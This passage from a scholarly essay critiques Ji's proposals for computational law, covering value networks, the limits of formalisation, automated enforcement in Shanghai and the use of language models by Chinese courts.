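Ji defends network analysis by pointing to researchers who have already applied it to law. His main precedent is the large American network mentioned earlier, which maps citations between majority opinions of the US Supreme Court. According to Ji, the researchers used citation counts and a directed form of Bonacich's measure. Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007) calculated both in *Network Analysis and the Law*, but they argued against relying on Bonacich's measure because many cases have never been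 cited. Those cases score zero and add nothing to the scores of the cases they cite, which lowers the scores of recent law in particular.

In the earlier citation example, this problem gives every judgment a score of zero. No judgment cites C or D, so both score zero. Only D cites B, so B scores zero too. Because B, C and D all score zero, so does A, even though all three cite it. Ji's own network avoids the problem because its links have no direction.

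Fowler and colleagues preferred a measure that gives each case two scores. A case has high inward relevance if well-grounded cases cite it, and high outward relevance if it cites influential cases. They tested the measure by predicting citations in the following year. When they included both inward relevance and plain citation counts in the prediction, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in inward relevance raised the chance of a citation by the Supreme Court by 51%, compared with 32% for the counts. Bonacich's measure did better on some tests, such as predicting citations by state courts. Still, the results are good evidence that a citation network contains information about which precedents courts will use.

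Research on case citations is much weaker evidence for what Ji wants to do. Fowler and colleagues point out that a judge's citation reflects a judgment that the cited case is relevant. The links in Ji's network don't record such judgments. He describes them as logical or rhetorical relations between topics, so someone has to decide which topics are related before the calculation starts.

Relevance is also different from priority. Fowler and colleagues count a citation in the same way whether the later court follows the earlier case or declines to, because a case can be relevant to a dispute without deciding it. Their rankings also change with the kinds of disputes litigants bring. Most of the top cases in 2005 concerned the First Amendment, which protects free speech and religion. In 1955, 19 of the top 20 involved the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states.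 It would be odd to conclude from this change that free speech had become a weightier value.

*Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) discusses experiments by Karen Cook and colleagues in which people in a network bargained over how to divide 24 points. In a five-person network, the person in the middle had two possible partners, each of whom could also deal with someone on the edge. These two partners did best, taking about 14 of the 24 points when they dealt with the person in the middle, because the people on the edge had no other good partner and were easy to exploit. Bonacich concluded that a connection to a strong partner can be a disadvantage when the two are rivals, and he changed his earlier formula to allow for this.

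Legal topics can be rivals too. "Protect reliance" and "protect freedom of will" may support each other in one case and conflict in another, and Ji's network records both kinds of link as a 1. Bonacich also warns that his measure can mislead unless the members of a network are equal in the other respects that matter. Whether legal values are equal in those respects is the question at issue.

The scores also depend on how finely someone divides up the topics. In Ji's example, A and B each link only to C. If an editor merged A and B into one topic, C's limit would fall from 1.00 to 0.88, and C would drop from a tie for first place to third. Struck's catalogue has many entries that could be merged in this way, such as the separate entries for the presumption of innocence, for resolving doubts in favour of the defendant, and for not convicting on suspicion alone. Vague topics such as "interest"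 and "appropriateness", on the other hand, would score highly because their vagueness connects them to almost everything in the catalogue.

Ji could make a better argument than the one he gives. If a topic supports many others, giving it up would mean revising much of the law, so a judge who cares about coherence has some reason to protect it. This argument works only if the links run in one direction and record only support. Even then, coherence is one value among several. An unjust legal system can be highly coherent, and a court may be right to depart from it.

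Researchers could test whether a topic's centrality predicts its priority. They could build the network from topics that judges cite in support of one another, find later cases in which two topics conflict, and check whether the more central one tends to prevail. Ji reports no such test. A positive result would make his weights a fair description of how judges already rank values, but it would not show that judges rank them well.

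## Where does formalisation stop, according to Ji and his critics?

In the 2019 article that contains the topic network, Ji also concluded that AI should only assist judges, because computers lack common sense, do not understand the words they process and learn from poor court records. Language models have since made much of what he said about common sense outdated, but they have not resolved his worry about who really decides a case.

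### Common sense, meaning and data

Ji names two main obstacles to computerising legal argument. One is the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a program to tell what is relevant. In Ji's account, a machine without common sense that faces a complex question has to consider every possible circumstance, and it never finishes. Yu Chengfeng explains that programmers of rule-based systems have to add "frame axioms", which state what has no bearing on what, and that these pile up until the system can't handle them. In the deposit dispute, for example, someone would have to write into a purely rule-based program that repainting the bedroom does not repair the kitchen worktop, which any person knows.

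The other obstacle is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. A program's symbols are connected to other symbols, not to things in the world, much as a dictionary in an unknown language explains each word with more unknown words. An expert system can record that a "burn" is a kind of "damage", but neither word is linked to an actual mark on a worktop.

Large language models have changed the frame problem most. Nobody lists frame axioms for them, because they learn everyday knowledge from text, and they would have no trouble with the bedroom and worktop examples. They may still miss a relevant fact, but Ji's description of a machine lost in endless possibilities no longer fits. It is harder to say whether symbol grounding has been solved, because philosophers disagree about what would count as understanding. However, a court needs less than understanding. Models that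 accept photographs can connect the word "burn" to an image, and a judge can check the result. Ji's example was weak even in 2019. He complained that a system shown a large grey animal could only report a 92% chance of an elephant and an 8% chance of a rhinoceros, but a human witness might be no surer, and courts routinely decide on uncertain evidence.

Ji also thought that deep learning could not yet handle the changeability, emotion and creativity of legal argumentation. Kevin Ashley, who developed HYPO, now uses language models for this kind of work. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) describes projects in which his students prompt the models with argument schemes, which are standard patterns of argument much like the scheme Ji borrowed from Toulmin.

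How far courts can trust the results is a separate question. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs* that the models' logical reasoning still falls short of judicial standards. They are introducing a remedy, so they have reason to stress the defect, and claims like this date quickly. Li, Feng and Ng make a more lasting point in *System L*, where they call legal reasoning "intrinsically normative" because it includes balancing policies and social values as well as careful logic. A model could therefore draw every inference correctly and still need someone to decide which policy counts for more.

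Better models help less with the data problems Ji described. He wrote that Chinese court data was poor and inconsistent in format, and that statistics can correct an error in one case while preserving an error that runs throughout the system. Suppose 90 of 100 courts wrongly let landlords deduct a cleaning fee. A tool that flags unusual decisions would flag the ten courts that got it right. A capable model might detect that the statute forbids the fee, but only if its designers have it compare judgments with the law as well as with each other.

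### The halting problem

The remaining technical limit Ji identifies is self-reference. He retells a Greek story about a teacher of rhetoric whose student will pay the second half of his fee after winning his first case. The teacher sues him. If the student wins, the contract requires him to pay. If he loses, the contract does not require it, but the court has just ordered him to pay. Ji compares such loops to Alan Turing's halting problem and concludes that smart courts should leave room for open discussion.

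Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D would then run forever if H's result was "stops", and stop if the result was "runs forever". If D were given its own text, H's result for D would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

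Turing's result resembles the contract only loosely. It concerns a program that must answer correctly in every possible case, while a court only has to settle the dispute in front of it. Here the court can decide based on the facts on the day the teacher sues. The student has not yet won a case, so he owes nothing and wins. The teacher can then sue again, and the student has to pay because he has now won a case.

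The comparison is only an analogy unless legal rules can encode arbitrary programs and deciding cases sometimes means deciding whether those programs stop. Ji does not try to show this. Even if he succeeded, he would rule out only a program that decides every conceivable case, which no human judge can do either. Self-reference is therefore a poor reason for keeping people in charge of courts.

### The paradox of rule by algorithm

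Ji's much better reason for limiting formalisation is that when courts use AI to remove the judge's subjectivity, they also remove legal argument, because the algorithm fixes in advance what the parties can usefully argue about and how much discretion the judge has. Ji says the trial then jumps from absolute objectivism to absolute subjectivism, because nobody can see how the algorithm reaches its results. He calls this the paradox of algorithmic dictatorship (算法独裁悖论).

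The last step needs more support, because an opaque program isn't necessarily subjective. It may treat the same facts the same way every time, unlike a judge whose decisions vary with mood. Ji (2021) provides some of that support in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*. He argues that if software drafts judgments, the judge and the data-processing company decide cases together, and it becomes hard to hold either responsible. Someone still chose the data and the weights, but the parties cannot question that person in court.

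Ji's main example is the Zichuan District Court in Shandong, which began using sentencing software in 2006. The court's president, Wang Jiandong, said that judges in this rural, mountainous area were often poorly qualified and abused their discretion. Ji takes this concern seriously and credits the court with trying to impose a common standard. He supports using such software to save searching and avoid omissions, but objects to requiring judges to base their decisions on it. The software leaves out local circumstances and tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words.

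Ji also quotes his own 1993 remark that China's earlier lawmakers might have designed automatic sentencing themselves if they had had computers, because they too fought arbitrariness by suppressing choice. The remark is awkward for his later programme, which aims to use computational law to restrain arbitrary power.

Ji also thinks it is not enough to call the machine's draft a reference text, because he expects judges with heavy caseloads and strict deadlines to rely on it sooner or later. The dangerous-driving experiment by his colleague Lin Xifen, in which participants relied on AI under pressure, gives this prediction some support.

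The 2021 article also contradicts the programme, or nearly does. In it, Ji says that expert systems cannot properly represent meta-rules, but in 2019 he had treated this inability as a research problem, and in 2022 he called for a meta-algorithm to solve it. The dates probably explain part of the discrepancy. Ji had published a Chinese article with almost the same title in 2018, and the English text covers the courts only up to 2017, so its scepticism may predate the programme. He still doesn't explain why he came to treat the limit as a problem to be solved.

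Both articles conclude that AI should remain an aid. In 2019 Ji accepted that deep learning might one day bring a leap in legal interpretation and argumentation, but even then he wanted legal experts to supervise it to prevent avoidable mistakes. That reason would weaken if the machine made fewer mistakes than its supervisors. His 2021 reasons for giving judges the final word are stronger. Judges have passed a strict selection, work in public, hear both sides and face review on appeal, and a program would not gain any of these features by becoming more accurate.

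### Hildebrandt's objection

Mireille Hildebrandt, who cites Ji for the assumptions behind "legal mathematics", goes further. In her *Introductory Address* to a 2023 conference, she argues that law is "fundamentally incomputable" because someone has to select the rule and decide what it means for the case, using discretion constrained by legal principles and human rights. Under the rule of law, an independent court does this, and the people affected can contest decisions there. She therefore regards the gap between a rule and its execution as a protection, because a government that could write a rule and have code carry it out directly would be the judge in its own case.

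Some of Hildebrandt's criticism does not apply to Ji, because they use "computational law" differently. Hildebrandt means law in which a computer's output has legal effect, for example when a predicted judgment decides a case, whereas Ji means a field of study. Hildebrandt concludes that computational law has no future in constitutional democracies, but a researcher can map citations or measure bias in a court's software without giving any output legal force. She also says it is a "guess" that China has invested in computational law in her sense.

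Her other points do apply to Ji. She warns that a tool without legal force can still change the law in practice, for instance when people defer to it. Ji had already predicted that draft judgments would have this effect.

The word "incomputable" is too strong. Turing proved that no program can solve a particular, precisely defined problem. Hildebrandt gives no such proof, and she accepts that what matters can be made computable, in different ways with different consequences. She draws on Wittgenstein for the point that following a rule always takes more than logic, but this is as true of human judges as of machines. The point supports the narrower claim that someone must have the authority to settle what a rule means and that the losing side must be able to challenge the answer, without showing that a machine's answers would be worse.

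This narrower claim is a serious problem for ranking values by formula. Hildebrandt objects that quantification treats values like measurable interests and ignores the qualitative decisions that come before any calculation. In Ji's topic network, for example, the ranking depends partly on how an editor divides the topics, and nobody in the courtroom would see that choice.

Ji could reply that judges weigh values anyway, usually without saying so, and that a formula makes the weights explicit. This is an advantage, because a tenant can challenge a weight of 0.2 for protecting the weaker party more easily than a judge's unspoken leaning. But suppose the tenant persuades the judge that the weight is wrong. If the judge may change it, the judge is still ranking the values and the formula only records the result. If not, whoever set the weights decided part of the case before anyone heard it.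 Ji wants both to restrain the judge and to leave room for argument, but here he has to choose between them, and a better algorithm would not settle that choice.

### Automated enforcement in Shanghai

Evidence from Shanghai partly supports Hildebrandt's guess about China. In *Automated law enforcement*, Zuo (2024) studied the blacklists in the city's social credit system, which include people who have not complied with court judgments. In April 2021 he interviewed 15 people in nine settings. They included two judges, a local legislator, and officials and managers who worked with the system. He found them through personal and professional contacts, took almost verbatim notes of most interviews instead of recording them, and compared their accounts with laws and online records.

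The technology was simple and made little use of machine learning. A judge in the enforcement department puts a debtor on the list. Software then passes the entry to other agencies, and the debtor can no longer book flights or high-speed trains. Judges have wide discretion over whom to list, and in most cases they cite a vague category, "other situations", with limited evidence. One official told Zuo that after listing a debtor, the judge can wait for evidence of assets to emerge. The list thus helps judges clear their backlog.

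So a computer's output has real consequences without a new human decision when courts enforce judgments, but not when they decide who owes what. Zuo found that automation let the courts enforce judgments on a large scale, but he also found rigid code and perverse incentives. He asks, for example, what would happen if a single mother on the list had to fly to her child in hospital. He concludes that automated enforcement works at scale only if people keep adjusting the code to laws and social norms, so that code complements law rather than replacing it.

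Zuo's fifteen interviews can show how such a system can work, but not how often it goes wrong. His interviewees supervised, managed or operated the system, and he identifies none of them as a blacklisted debtor. His finding that human judgement stays necessary is convincing, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person already makes the decision that starts the process, often on little evidence, and automation then spreads the effects of that decision.

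### Closed rules and open learning

Yu wants legal AI to combine rule-based and data-driven approaches, which its designers usually separate. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he holds that law must be closed in its norms, so that only law determines what counts as law, but open in what it learns about the world. Rule-based AI provides the closure, and data-driven AI provides the openness. Yu classes large language models as data-driven and fears that they will shift the balance towards openness.

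One of his examples is a speed limit tailored to each driver's record, which would weaken the idea that the same rule applies to everyone. Another is predictive policing, where police act on a program's prediction before the outcome is known, and even afterwards it is hard to prove the program wrong. If crime rises where the program predicted it, the prediction looks correct, but if crime falls, the risk may never have been as high as predicted.

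As a remedy, Yu proposes formal AI for clear cases, regulatory AI for policy goals, and a "reflexive" layer that limits both through basic rights and procedures for objection. He also describes law as a network in which each decision changes the weights of the connections between norms. This is a useful correction to Ji, whose network calculates its weights from a fixed map of topics. But Yu offers no design that anyone could build and test. His complaint that a data-driven system must be retrained to handle new legal problems is also out of date, because a current language model can read a new statute along with the question.

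Jiang Chao (2022) argues in *Possibility and Limitation of Legal Algorithmization* that law may borrow the techniques of algorithms but should keep its distance from them in its core values. He warns against letting the scientific search for truth erode justice, trusting pure rational design, and treating law only as a tool. By this standard, Ji's citation maps are acceptable but his meta-algorithm is not.

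The line is hard to apply because technical choices often involve value judgements. A program that retrieves similar cases needs a measure of similarity, and in the deposit dispute, whether that measure includes the tenant's income matters a great deal. Yang Zhiwen's *On Legal Reasoning Dilemmas of Digital Justice* rightly lists the similarity of cases among things that are hard to standardise.

### Language models in Chinese courts

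Chinese courts have meanwhile moved on to language models. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court introduced its own model, Faxin, in November 2024. In an official opinion of December 2022, the court had already called for AI assistance at every stage of judicial work by 2030.

The official position on responsibility is close to Ji's. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin reported in *Two Sessions* (2026). In *On Digital Courts* (论数字法院), Jia Yu (2024) likewise insists that the judge's position must not change however far digital courts develop. But the courts he describes continuously check the quality of their own work and issue risk warnings. A judge who has to answer a warning after departing from the usual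 result still has the authority to decide, but also has a new reason to follow the usual result.

Liu and Li (2024) report in *How do judges use large language models?* that judges at a court in Shenzhen first reach a decision, then have the model write reasons for it, and finally revise those reasons into the judgment. Liu and Li expect this division of labour to last however good the models become, because judges remain accountable.

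The Shenzhen procedure avoids the outcome Ji feared most, since the algorithm does not decide the case, but it may still bring about the other half of his paradox. Writing out reasons can make a judge notice that a decision is unsound. A model that produces fluent reasons for whatever the judge has decided removes that check, and a more fluent model removes it more thoroughly. Liu and Li suggest that the process may reinforce judges' prior beliefs and so amplify their errors, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

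Ji's recent writing on AI does not address this problem. In *Accelerationism* (加速主義), Ji (2026) discusses language models mainly as background to a political movement that wants to speed up technology. He opens by contrasting thinkers who believe a computer cannot program intuition and feeling with those who, like Leibniz, believe everything is computable. He doesn't say which view his own value function fits. He drew on Leibniz in 2019, but in 2021 he named tacit knowledge as a limit on AI in court.

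Yang's proposals are more practical. He wants courts to keep decision-making a dialogue, reserve room for discretion and let parties object when a court treats an earlier case as similar to theirs. In the deposit dispute, a tenant could then argue that the precedent the software found should not count because it concerned a furnished flat. In Shenzhen, the equivalent would be for judges to write down their main reasons before seeing the model's. The parties could then challenge the reasons that led to the decision.
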